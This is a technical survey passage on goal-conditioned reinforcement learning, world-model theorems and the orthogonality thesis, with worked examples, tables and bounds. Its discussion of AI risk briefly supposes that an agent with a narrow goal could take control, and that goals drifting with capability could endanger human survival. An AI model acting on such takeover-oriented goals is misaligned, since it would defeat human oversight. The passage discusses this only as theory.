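The amount of experience matters too. In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary contrastive agents still could not reliably push or pick up a block after a million steps, at most a hundredth of what the deep networks used. They designed their own agents so that rotating the whole scene rotates the robot's movement by the same angle, and these agents learned from fewer steps than the ordinary ones.

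### What the agents are given

These agents learn without a reward function, but their designers still decide which parts of the state count as the goal, such as the ant's position but not its posture. The designers also choose which goals to command during training and where episodes start.

In the depth experiments, Wang and colleagues trained each network from scratch to control one body in one environment. They measured success in that same environment, apart from one test with longer routes than those in training. An ant's high score in the big maze is therefore evidence that the network learned that maze's dynamics thoroughly, but we can't tell from it whether the skill would carry over to another maze.

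Goals are also states, so a user can specify where the agent should end up but not how it gets there. The vaulting humanoid's goal gave a location and did not rule out going over the wall. The user also cannot instruct the agent to avoid something or to maximize a quantity. Eysenbach and colleagues left open how contrastive methods might apply to reinforcement learning problems in general.

Relying on self-collected data also limits learning. A state that the agent never reaches never appears as a positive example, so the critic has no data on which actions lead there. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues ran into this on the hard pushing task, where the arm rarely touched the cube by chance and learning stalled.

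The contrastive critic depends on the agent's commanded goals as well as on the environment, even though its training examples leave those goals out. The goals determine where the agent goes, and so which futures enter the buffer and how often. In the two-door example, the critic undervalued door A only because the agent had usually gone through it to get somewhere else.

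## The view that competence is neutral between goals

An agent that knows how its environment responds to its actions should be able to use that knowledge for any goal the environment allows. On this view, the contrastive critic undervalued door A because of a flaw in its learning method, and a better learner would have judged both doors correctly for every goal. The case for the view rests on a philosophical argument about how designers could build agents and on several theorems, the first from 2025, about what a competent goal-conditioned agent must have learned.

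### The goal as a replaceable part

Bostrom supports the orthogonality thesis by observing that a search for good plans can serve any goal. The search must predict each plan's results, and only the ranking of those results depends on the goal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) describes such a design, in which a utility function assigns a number to every outcome and a planner looks for the actions with the highest expected number. If the programmers write the utility function as a separate component, they can replace it without changing the planner.

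Arbital argues that how many paperclips a plan would produce is a factual question, which someone with no interest in paperclips can answer as well as someone who wants them. An agent that is good at such questions becomes a paperclip maximizer if it always carries out the plan it predicts will produce the most paperclips. Theorists have written formulas for agents of this kind that leave the choice of utility function open. Nobody could run these agents, because they are larger than their environments. But anyone who rejects orthogonality has to explain why programmers could turn one of these formulas into an efficient program for some goals and not for others.

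Armstrong imagines an agent with unlimited computing power whose job is to design a practical program that pursues some goal G. If it could find one, then a practical program with goal G can exist, even though the agent that designed it can't. Armstrong also imagines an oracle that accurately predicts the consequences of decisions. Engineers could connect it to an ordinary agent with goal G, which would ask the oracle what each of its options leads to and choose the one that best serves G. The combined system would pursue G with the oracle's predictive skill. Anyone who rejects this would have to believe that only systems with certain goals can predict well, and that they would lose the skill if their goals changed.

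Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals too complicated for the agent to handle. He also concedes that neural networks have no separate utility function to swap. For them he relies on looser methods, such as adding a component that checks progress towards the new goal and rewards or punishes the rest of the system.

Arbital also reports a doubt from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks there is a significant probability that only some goals would stay stable in powerful, practical systems, perhaps because training can adequately supervise only goals that depend directly on sense data. Hindsight experience replay has a related restriction, since the trainer must be able to compute from the state whether the agent has met its goal.

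### What a goal input adds

A goal-conditioned policy looks like a version of this design that people can run. The environment's dynamics are the same for every goal, which is why relabeling and Horde's shared stream of experience work, so we have reason to expect the rest of the network to serve many goals.

The resemblance to Armstrong's design is incomplete, though. In that design, anyone can read the program and see that the planner doesn't depend on the goals it has served. A trained network takes the goal as an input, but its weights could implement either a planner or a large collection of habits, one for each region of the goal space. The five-column corridor table is an extreme case of such a collection, because it does no planning.

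Even a table of values contains more than habits, however. Dhiman and colleagues objected that a value function mixes the environment's dynamics with the location of the reward. With a single goal, nobody can separate them again. With values for every goal, it is usually possible. Let W(s′, g) be the worth of arriving in state s′ when the goal is g, which is 1 if s′ is the goal and γV(s′, g) otherwise. With the corridor's rewards, the Bellman equation becomes

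Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′, g)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Each goal supplies one equation for the same unknown probabilities. In an environment with 20 states that can all be goals, there are 20 equations for 20 unknowns, which is normally enough to solve for them. An agent with exact values for every goal has therefore stored its environment's dynamics, even if it learned by model-free methods. But the values have to be right for all the goals. If the network's estimates are wrong for goals it never practised, the solution will be wrong too.

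### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that uses only the agent's choices, not its values. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can always observe the state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. People use "world model" for everything from learned simulators to video generators, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, but Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of every transition probability with a bounded error.

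The goals are more elaborate than in most goal-conditioned learning. A basic goal specifies a set of states, actions or both, and whether the agent must reach it now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of basic goals, and its depth n is the length of the list. A composite goal is a set of sequential goals, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repair steps in order or find an engineer and report the fault.

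The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the history so far and a composite goal as input. If its failure rate is δ, then for every composite goal of depth n or less, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. For example, if δ is 0.2 and the best agent would get the machine fixed or reported half the time, this agent must do so at least 40% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

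The proof shows how a tester can find out what the agent has learned about one transition. Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and suppose that it is really 0.7. The tester gives the agent a goal with two incompatible options:

- Start with action a, then try the transition ten times and land in s′ at most k times.
- Start with a different action b, then try the transition ten times and land in s′ more than k times.

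The best agent can always get back to s for another try, so its chance of success depends only on P and k. The binomial distribution gives the chances:

| k | At most k landings in s′ | More than k landings in s′ | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | b |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | b |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | a |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | a |

The tester raises k one step at a time and watches only the agent's first action. An agent with δ = 0 switches from b to a at k = 7, so the tester divides 7 by the ten tries and estimates P as 0.7. Repeating this for every transition produces a complete world model.

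A less reliable agent blurs the switch. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the less likely option whenever that option is at least half as likely as the other. It might then switch at any k from 6 to 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, the bound is √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. A depth of 51 allows 25 tries, because each try uses two basic goals and the opening action uses one. If the agent achieves a quarter of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.75), the bound only doubles, to 0.2. With δ = 0 and a depth of 5,001, it is 0.01. So even a fairly unreliable agent must know its environment well if it keeps up that success rate on very long sequences.

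The guarantee is weak for rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0 and n = 51, the bound is 0.02, which is twice the probability. An agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the conditions. This matters if a later goal depends on the event.

The most useful part of the proof for the neutral view is that it needs only a small fraction of all composite goals, about n for each transition. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can master some sets of simple tasks only if it knows enough to pursue any goal in principle. They suggest this could explain how large AI models acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. Training on varied tasks would push a model to learn how the world works, and that knowledge would then help with new tasks.

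### A test with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

At a depth setting of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. Deeper goals also reduced the error, which for the most experienced agents fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and did not change with further depth. An error of about 0.03 is probably close to the lowest that those agents' experience allows. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent tries each combination about 100 times. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.2, its observed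 frequency after 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

The agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because at every amount of experience and every depth they failed completely on some goals. This makes δ = 1, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The procedure still recovered the model because average performance was good. This is encouraging for the neutral view, since real agents also have isolated failures.

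However, every agent in the experiment was model-based. It estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan for each goal. The experiment therefore shows that a tester can recover a model from behaviour without looking inside the agent, but not that a network trained with hindsight experience replay or contrastive learning contains such a model.

### Goals that need no world model

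Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need a world model if all its goals concern only the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If two buttons turn a light green with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the first is the better choice, as it would be if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so we can't infer anything about them even from a perfect agent's choices.

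A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its list, not the number of steps needed to reach them. "Eventually reach cell 5" has depth 1 from anywhere in the corridor, and so does eventually reaching the far end of a corridor of a thousand cells. At depth n = 1, the theorem's formula divides by zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The result about next-step goals doesn't apply to these goals either, because it covers only goals that the agent must meet immediately.

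Without knowing anything about its environment, an agent can succeed at every goal of the form "eventually reach this state". If every state is reachable from every other and there is no deadline, an agent that moves at random will reach any given state with probability 1. The agents in earlier experiments had step limits or discounted rewards, so moving at random would have scored badly and they must have learned something about routes. The 2025 theorem can't be used to measure how much they learned, because it applies to agents that accept ordered lists of goals with alternatives, and Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot arm accepted only a target position. The equations for recovering dynamics from values fit the arm better, but they assume accurate values for every goal.

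### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skill

Several papers from 2026 relax the conditions of the original theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent could otherwise toss a coin between the two options, achieve at least half the best possible success rate and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. With 25 tries, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the error can be as large as 0.28, compared with 0.13 for an agent that never randomizes.

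Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomize. The tester can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of counting successes. Suppose P = 0.2. A single success has a 20% chance, seven failures in a row have a 21% chance, and eight in a row have a 17% chance. A perfect agent prefers seven failures to one success and one success to eight failures, which places P between 0.188 and 0.203. Each goal has only two alternatives, and the tester needs far fewer combinations than in the original proof.

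In the extension to hidden states, Cifuentes proves that an agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities if it does well on the test goals, even if it sees the same thing in every state and so never knows where it is. The best policy chooses between the two options with its first action and then moves at random. Only the first choice takes any knowledge, because with no deadline the random moves eventually make all the tries. Such an agent could know every transition probability and still be unable to tell whether it had reached its goal.

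This happens because the goals refer to the true states, which the agent can't see. If they referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying probabilities. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav handle hidden states differently, by letting the tester reset the environment and recreate the same situation many times. The model they recover predicts the agent's observations.

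*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the failure rate on the worst goal with an average over the test goals, which helps explain the result with 20 states. Total failure on a few goals adds little to the average error. The proof treats each choice as a bet. If one option has a 75% chance of success and the other 25%, an agent that picks the wrong one 30% of the time succeeds 60% of the time, a fifth below the best possible rate. An agent with a small average loss can therefore make only a few wrong bets when the odds are clearly unequal, so most of its choices are informative.

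*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is more damaging to the neutral view. It proves that, for agents that always make the same choice given the same state and goal, no fixed failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth unless the agent is optimal. Small weaknesses compound over a long list of subgoals. If an agent performs some step 1% less reliably than the best policy, its success rate on a goal that requires 500 repetitions of that step is only 0.7% of the best possible rate. The 2025 theorem is still valid because it sets a maximum depth. But Richens and colleagues also say that a tester can make the model as accurate as desired by increasing the depth while δ stays fixed, and the imperfect agents covered by the 2026 proof can't keep δ fixed indefinitely.

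Lu and colleagues therefore expect real agents to understand some transitions well and others badly. For example, completing a purchase on a website may depend on logging in and choosing the right item, and an agent can succeed with wrong ideas about the rest of the site. Their method tests one transition at a time and bounds the error for that transition alone. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, the bound is about 0.04. But the algorithm certifies a transition by checking the agent's choices against the true probability, so the tester must already know that probability.

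### From having the knowledge to using it

All these theorems start with competence across a range of goals and conclude that the agent has knowledge of its environment. The neutral view instead requires that practice on some goals produces competence on others. Richens and colleagues come closest by showing that an agent that has mastered a small set of test goals has learned the dynamics of its environment. The dynamics are enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal, but that policy still has to be computed.

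An agent could be a huge lookup table that lists the best action for every either-or goal in the proof in every situation. It would meet the theorem's conditions for those goals, and a tester could recover a complete world model from its choices. But the agent could not use that model to pursue a goal that isn't in the table. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Neural networks, unlike lookup tables, do generalize, but the theorem doesn't establish how far.

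The result gives Armstrong's oracle argument some support. An engineer could recover the model from the lookup table's choices and connect it to a planner with a new goal. The combination would pursue that goal competently, as long as its plans did not depend on transitions that the model got wrong. So an agent that is sufficiently competent at one set of goals provides most of what an engineer needs to build an agent for other goals in the same environment. This is evidence for orthogonality as a claim about which agents can exist, but not evidence that the original agent is neutral between goals.

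The method would also require too many questions outside small examples. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 2,000 possible transitions. With 25 tries per goal, a tester who finds each switch by repeatedly halving the range of k needs about five questions per transition, or 10,000 in total. The number of transitions grows with the square of the number of states, and a robot arm's states are continuous.

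Even a perfect transition model covers only goals in the same environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing a new goal in an unchanged one. Suppose a state records both a room's temperature and a thermometer's reading, and the two always change together. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other. If someone then breaks the thermometer, the agent has no basis for predicting what will happen to the room's temperature.

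As Nayebi emphasizes, the theorems also don't require an agent to learn distinctions that are irrelevant to its test goals. If none of those goals depends on whether a box is red or blue, the agent can do perfectly well on them while treating red and blue boxes alike. A user who later asks it to fetch a red box would be relying on knowledge that the theorems don't guarantee it has.

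## The view that competence takes the shape of the training goals

An agent has limited training time and a network of limited size, and training uses both for the goals that come up. According to the view that competence takes the shape of the training goals, the agent therefore learns what those goals require and little else. The world-model theorems don't rule this out, because they assume an agent that is already good at a wide range of goals.

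### When the mix of goals matters

Training a goal-conditioned policy means maximizing a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ p(g) J_g(π)

Here J_g(π) is the expected return when the goal is g, and p(g) is that goal's share of training, including any relabeled copies. A goal with a small p(g) adds little to the total, so an agent could apparently neglect it without lowering the total much.

But an agent that can handle each goal separately gains nothing by neglecting any of them. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, use the same sum to score an agent on the goals that users will ask for. They point out that the weights don't affect the value of any single goal, because J_g depends only on the environment and on what the agent does when its goal is g. A policy that does as well as possible on every goal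 therefore maximizes the sum whatever the weights are. In the corridor, making goal 4 ten times as common as goal 1 changes no entry in the table of optimal values.

The weights do have to be above zero. If goal 1 never comes up, the agent can do anything when asked for cell 1 and still get the highest possible total.

A network also doesn't have a separate set of parameters for each goal. In the simplest case of sharing, a single parameter w has to serve as the value estimate for two goals, whose true values are 1 and 0. The agent practises the first goal 90% of the time and the second 10%. Training minimizes the average squared error:

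0.9(w − 1)² + 0.1w²

The slope of this expression is 1.8(w − 1) + 0.2w, which is zero at w = 0.9. The estimate is off by 0.1 for the common goal and by 0.9 for the rare one. If the agent practised the goals in the opposite proportions, w would be 0.1 and the errors would swap. With two parameters, one per goal, each estimate would settle on its true value whatever the proportions.

Even then, the proportions affect how long learning takes. Suppose each estimate starts 1 away from its target, and each training step changes it by a tenth of the slope of the loss. The common goal's error shrinks by 18% per step and the rare goal's by 2%. After 20 steps, the common goal has 2% of its error left and the rare goal has 67%. The rare goal's error takes almost 200 steps to fall to 2%.

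Sharing one network across goals can hurt a policy more than a value estimate. Suppose the network can't distinguish a goal on the agent's right from one on its left, so the agent steps right with probability w for both and left otherwise. If the goal is on the right 90% of the time, the success rate is 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w. This is highest at w = 1, so the best policy under this restriction always goes right and never reaches the rarer goal.

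### Goals that compete

Real networks have millions of parameters, so only experiments can show whether their goals compete in this way. There is some evidence that they do. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that policies became worse at reaching nearby goals when their training included more distant relabeled goals. This happened both when the goals came from further ahead in each trajectory and when random states from the dataset replaced some of them. The policies' actions also became less sensitive to the goal input.

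The corridor offers a possible explanation for this, at least for a policy that imitates relabeled steps. Suppose an agent wandered at random in a long corridor, and the trainer relabels one of its steps with a later state, the next cell to the right. If the agent reached that cell one step later, the recorded action was a step right. If it arrived three steps later, it took two steps right and one left in some order, so the recorded action was a step right only two times in three. At 99 steps, the chance is 50 in 99, barely better than a coin toss. The goal is one cell away in every case, but examples with long delays carry almost no information about how to reach it, so mixing them in dilutes the useful ones.

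The number of goals can matter as well as their distance. Matthews and colleagues trained agents in their survival game for a billion steps on goal sets of different sizes. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that learns from each step only about the goal the agent is pursuing, did steadily worse as the set grew. With all 512 goals, each goal gets an average of about two million steps. Their own method, which updates every goal from every step, held steady once the set had more than about 150 goals. Much of PPO's decline therefore seems to come from too few updates per goal, which a better algorithm can fix, rather than from conflict between the goals.

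A few goals went against the trend. PPO got better at making a stone pickaxe as the set of goals grew, probably because some of the added goals were stepping stones that led the agent to explore in useful directions. So practice on one goal can help with another, as the neutral view predicts, but here it may have helped by changing what experience the agent collected.

Training also fixes what counts as reaching a goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare three common definitions: being at the goal as much as possible, being there at one exact moment, and getting there within a time limit. They prove that the best policies under these definitions can differ even in the same environment. In one of their examples, an agent has to cross a river by jumping or by taking a bridge. Suppose a jump takes one step and succeeds 8% of the time, a failed jump sweeps the agent away, and the bridge takes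 five steps. With a limit of three steps, the agent should jump. If it earns discounted reward for every step it spends at the goal, as in contrastive reinforcement learning, it should take the bridge, which is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66 against 0.08 for the jump. An agent trained to reach the far bank within three steps learns to jump, and it will jump even when it has plenty of time.

### The cost of serving every goal

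In the essay *orthogonality is expensive*, AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that this kind of specialization normally results from efficient learning. Model-free agents have no separate planner of the kind Armstrong describes, so a policy that suits one reward function may do very badly under another.

Engineers build model-free agents anyway because they need less computation and memory. The agent does its planning once, during training, instead of before every action. It can ignore any feature of the environment that doesn't affect its reward, and it can store responses to recurring situations. If an agent in the corridor always has cell 5 as its goal, the rule "step right" is all it needs. That rule takes almost no memory, but it is wrong in every cell if the goal changes to cell 1.

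Training on many goals rules out the crudest shortcuts, since always stepping right fails once cell 1 is also a goal. But the agent can still learn a shortcut that works for all the practised goals. If it always starts in cell 1 and its goals are always cells 3 to 5, it can succeed every time without learning to step left. Random exploration and relabeling might give it practice at stepping left, but it doesn't need that practice to reach those goals.

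Millidge describes full flexibility as one end of a trade-off, with different designs at different points along it. The essay does not measure where goal-conditioned agents fall. It does give a reason to expect efficient learners to ignore distinctions irrelevant to their goals, which the world-model theorems allow.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a summary of the essay appeared, objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which AIs are possible, not about whether anyone can replace a particular AI's goal. Another commenter answered that the thesis is then trivially true, and that arguments about AI risk usually depend on the stronger claim that a simple AI with a silly goal will keep that goal as it becomes highly intelligent. That claim may not hold if goals and abilities are closely linked, as the second commenter thinks they are in deep learning.

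The first commenter agreed that the thesis alone implies little, but read the risk argument differently. On this reading, an AI's goal starts out useful and shifts slightly as the AI becomes more capable. Almost any shift would be dangerous, because only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival.

The objection is correct as a reading of the thesis, which allows for designs that can't take on every goal. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent with bounded computing resources. It can only pursue goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to rework it to pursue the goal of making large diamonds.

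Even the strong form of the thesis could be true if Millidge is right. Suppose it takes about as much training to produce an agent that only goes to cell 5 as one that only goes to cell 1. Then neither goal is especially hard, although neither agent can do the other's job. According to Millidge, the hard part is building one agent that can switch between all goals while it is running. A goal-conditioned policy is an attempt to build such an agent, so its failures on new goals would support Millidge's argument.

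### Obliqueness

Jessica Taylor doubts that goals and abilities can be separated even in principle. Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the idea that all agents converge on the same final goals as they become more intelligent. Taylor's alternative, the "obliqueness thesis," is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree, because agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

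Taylor argues that the same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and values. An agent in cell 3 of the corridor might go right because it values cell 5 twice as much as cell 1, or because it values them equally but believes the way to cell 1 is blocked half the time. Either way, it sees going right as worth twice as much as going left. Taylor treats this as one of the weaker arguments. It has less force for a goal-conditioned policy, because the user states the goal and nobody has to infer it from behaviour.

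Taylor also argues that people and machines express their goals in terms of the concepts they have, and that learning changes those concepts. A version of this applies to goal-conditioned policies. In a two-stream network, the part that embeds the goal learns at the same time as the rest, so how the network represents the input "cell 5" depends on its training, even though the user always means the same thing by it.

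*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that builds on Taylor's, accepts that an AI could have a bizarre goal but argues that such goals would not last. An agent with a narrow goal has to keep translating it into new concepts as its understanding changes, which takes effort. Rivals that value intelligence and keeping their options open for their own sake would avoid that effort and tend to win. The essay concedes that an agent with a narrow goal might still take control before competition could eliminate it.

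The essay supports its argument mostly with analogies to evolution and human culture, and it names findings that would count against it, such as models that keep their literal training targets as they become more capable. If the argument is right, it also counts against the view that practice shapes competence, because open-ended competition would gradually erase the effects of the training goals. The argument yields no prediction for the agents in these experiments, which neither modify themselves nor compete.

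### Choosing which goals to practise

Researchers have long designed training as if the choice of goals matters. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), most methods still draw goals from a fixed and often uniform distribution, although many of those goals are trivial, unreachable or redundant. Several earlier methods adapted the distribution during training. Florensa and colleagues' Goal GAN (2018) trained a generator to propose goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent reached only some of the time. Skew-Fit, from Pong and colleagues (2019), aimed for an even spread over the states the agent could reach. MEGA, from Pitis and colleagues (2020), chose goals that the agent had rarely achieved before.

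All three methods change both the agent's experience and the weights in the sum, so either change could explain their success. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* applies the idea to fixed recordings, where the choice of goals can't affect exploration. It draws training tasks from a distribution learned from the recorded behaviour, rather than uniformly, and reports better results on new tasks. The choice of training tasks can therefore matter even when the experience stays the same.

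Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, followed individual goals through training, which earlier work had mostly not done. Their agents used Q-learning with hindsight relabeling, ignored the environment's own reward and chose their own goals, so no goal had any special value. They compared three rules for choosing goals, each with some purely random choices mixed in:

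- **Uniform:** every observation is equally likely to be the goal.
- **Novelty:** each region of the environment gets the weight 1 / (v + 0.01)ⁿ, where v is the share of all steps that the agent has spent there. With n = 1, a region with 1% of the steps is about 25 times as likely to supply the goal as a region with 50%.
- **Intermediate success:** the weight is 1 / (|s − t| + 0.01)ⁿ, where s is the agent's success rate in the region and t is a target rate. With n = 1 and a target of 50%, a region where the agent succeeds half the time is about 50 times as likely as one it has mastered.

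In Cliff Walking, a deterministic grid of 48 cells, the agents learned the best route to every reachable goal at nearly the same time under all three rules. This matches the mathematical prediction for a network with enough capacity and training time for all its goals. The average success rate levelled off at about 80% only because ten of the cells can't be reached.

Frozen Lake is another small grid, but the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Average success settled quickly, but success on individual goals fluctuated widely. The intermediate-success rule did worse than the others here. If the best possible policy reaches a goal only half the time, a rule that targets 50% success keeps choosing that goal long after the agent has nothing left to learn about it.

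Chance could explain some of the swings in Frozen Lake, but not those in the last environment, a deterministic simulation of a car that has to build up momentum to climb either of two hills. There too, average success rose slowly while the agents gained and lost the ability to reach individual goals. They reached the top of the harder hill sooner than an agent that learned from the environment's reward, but they couldn't do it reliably.

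Åström and colleagues suspect that the agents forgot some goals while practising others, or that training was unstable for some other reason, but their experiments don't separate the two. If the agents did forget, the goals were competing, much as the single parameter w moves back and forth when each goal in turn dominates recent training. Either way, an agent that treats all goals alike can still be better at some goals than others at any given moment, and the average hides this. Someone who stopped training and used the agent for one goal might find it skilled or useless at that goal, depending on when they stopped.

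A uniform or carefully graded set of training goals is not always best. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) describes contrastive agents that always pursued the same difficult goal when collecting experience. The tasks were to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins, insert a peg into a hole, and reach the end of a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 75 million steps on any of the three robot-arm tasks, or in 40 million steps in the maze.

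The agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts on the box task and 15,895 on the peg task, and the averages for the other two tasks fell in between. They ended with much higher success rates than agents that practised easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. Long before they succeeded, the robot-arm agents had learned to move the gripper, then nudge the object, and then pick it up. They also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid until it flipped over.

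One goal produced a series of skills, but that goal controlled only the collection of experience. The critic learned from whatever states the agent reached, and the policy trained on many goals. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy on the single goal alone, it did worse. In the weighted sum, the agents practised a broad range of goals, which grew as they reached new states, so the result is consistent with the view that competence takes the shape of the training goals.

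The single goal did affect how far that range grew. In the robot-arm tasks, Liu and colleagues counted how many different positions the object reached during training. The count rose quickly at first and began to level off once the agent could reliably reach its goal, so an easier goal might have given the agent experience of a smaller part of the environment. They evaluated the agents only on the commanded goal, so it is unclear how well the same policies would have done on other goals.

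The goal also didn't determine which technique the agent learned. In the bin task, agents that differed only in their random seed learned different techniques. One pushed the block and flicked it across, another picked it up gently, and others varied their technique depending on where the block started.

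## Goals outside the training range

The neutral view predicts that an agent's skill will carry over to goals beyond the ones it practised, while the rival view predicts that the skill will weaken on those goals. Researchers can compare these predictions by training an agent on one region of the goal space and testing it on another.

### Half a circle of goals

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, built a simple test with goals outside the training range. A point robot moves on a plane, and its state and goal are both positions. Each action moves it by at most 1 along each axis. For every goal, the optimal rule is to head straight there as fast as the limit allows, so an agent that learned this rule could reach any point on the plane.

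The training goals lie mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lie all the way round that circle and another of radius 20. The agents learn offline, from a fixed set of recordings, and can't try anything for themselves. One set contains ten clean recordings of good behaviour, and another contains ten noisy ones. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

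| Method | Clean, radius 10 | Clean, radius 20 | Noisy, radius 10 | Noisy, radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with relabeling (DDPG + HER) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning (CQL + HER) | 39 | 1 | 52 | 16 |
| Plain imitation | 67 | 45 | 29 | 6 |
| Imitation with relabeling (GCSL) | 72 | 3 | 66 | 12 |
| Weighted imitation (WGCSL) | 82 | 40 | 94 | 53 |
| Weighted imitation, extended (GOAT) | 86 | 48 | 94 | 69 |

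About half of the test goals at radius 10 are on the practised side, so an agent could score 50 there without any extrapolation.

Offline Q-learning fails because it overestimates the value of untried actions. An agent that learns by acting would try such an action, get less reward than predicted and lower its estimate. Offline, nothing corrects the estimate, and the policy picks the actions whose values are most inflated. *Swapped goal-conditioned offline reinforcement learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how these errors compound once the policy drifts away from the recorded behaviour. In the point-robot test, the agent avoided the recorded actions and wandered along odd paths. It missed even the practised goals, so its score of 0 reflects a general failure to learn offline. With fifty noisy recordings, it reached 60% of goals at radius 10 and 16% at radius 20.

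Pessimistic Q-learning is the usual remedy. It lowers the value estimates of actions missing from the recordings so that the policy avoids them. But if every recorded path runs upwards from the centre, this also penalises the downward steps needed to reach goals in the lower half. When Yang and colleagues trained on clean recordings of this kind, the pessimistic agent stayed in the upper half, and none of the five strengths of pessimism they tried got above 9% at radius 20. With fifty noisy recordings, which cover more of the plane, the agent reached 84% and 75%.

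Plain imitation has neither problem, because it uses no value estimates. Trained on clean recordings, it reached 45% of the goals at radius 20. With noisy recordings, it copied the noise, and its success rate fell to 6%.

Weighted imitation also copies recorded actions, but it copies the better ones more strongly. Training maximizes the average of

w(s, a, g′) · log π(a | s, g′)

over relabeled steps, where the weight w grows with the advantage A of the action:

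A = r + γV(s′, g′) − V(s, g′)

The advantage A is positive if the action left the agent better off than expected. The main factor in the weight w is e^(2A), so an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets about seven times the weight of one with an advantage of −0.5. In most of the experiments, actions in the bottom 80% by advantage then keep a twentieth of their weight.

Weighted imitation uses the value estimates to help rank recorded actions and never searches for the action with the highest estimate, so an inflated value for an untried action has much less influence. It also has no penalty for unusual actions, so the network can extend the pattern in the good actions to new goals. The two weighted methods did better with noisy recordings than with clean ones, probably because noise adds movements in more directions and these methods can discard the bad ones.

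### A bound with a term for the gap

Yang and colleagues also proved a bound on how far a policy can fall short of an expert on test goals:

shortfall ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² · [ ε₁ + ε₂ + d₁(T, S) + √( (log 2|Π| + log(1/δ)) / 2m ) ]

The shortfall is the difference in expected return, and R is the largest possible reward. The error ε₁ measures how badly the policy imitates the weighted data, and ε₂ measures how far the weighted data differ from what the expert would do. The square-root term shrinks as the number of samples m grows. It also contains |Π|, the number of policies to choose from, and δ, the probability that the bound fails.

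The remaining term, d₁(T, S), is the distribution shift between the test pairs T and the training pairs S of states and goals. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that T and S give to the same set of pairs. If all training goals lie on the upper half of the circle and test goals are spread evenly around it, the lower half has probability 0 in training and 0.5 in testing, so d₁ is 1. If none of the test goals lie in the training range, d₁ is 2, its maximum. The term therefore grows with the share of test goals outside the training range, but a goal at radius 1,000 adds no more to it than a goal at radius 11.

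The bound is also very loose. With the discount factor of 0.98 that the researchers used and a maximum reward of 1, the factor in front of the brackets is 5,000. No policy can fall short by more than 50, which is the return from earning 1 at every step forever, so the bound allows complete failure after a shift of only 0.01. It can't explain why weighted imitation reached 53% of the goals at radius 20, because it includes no assumptions about how a network behaves beyond its data.

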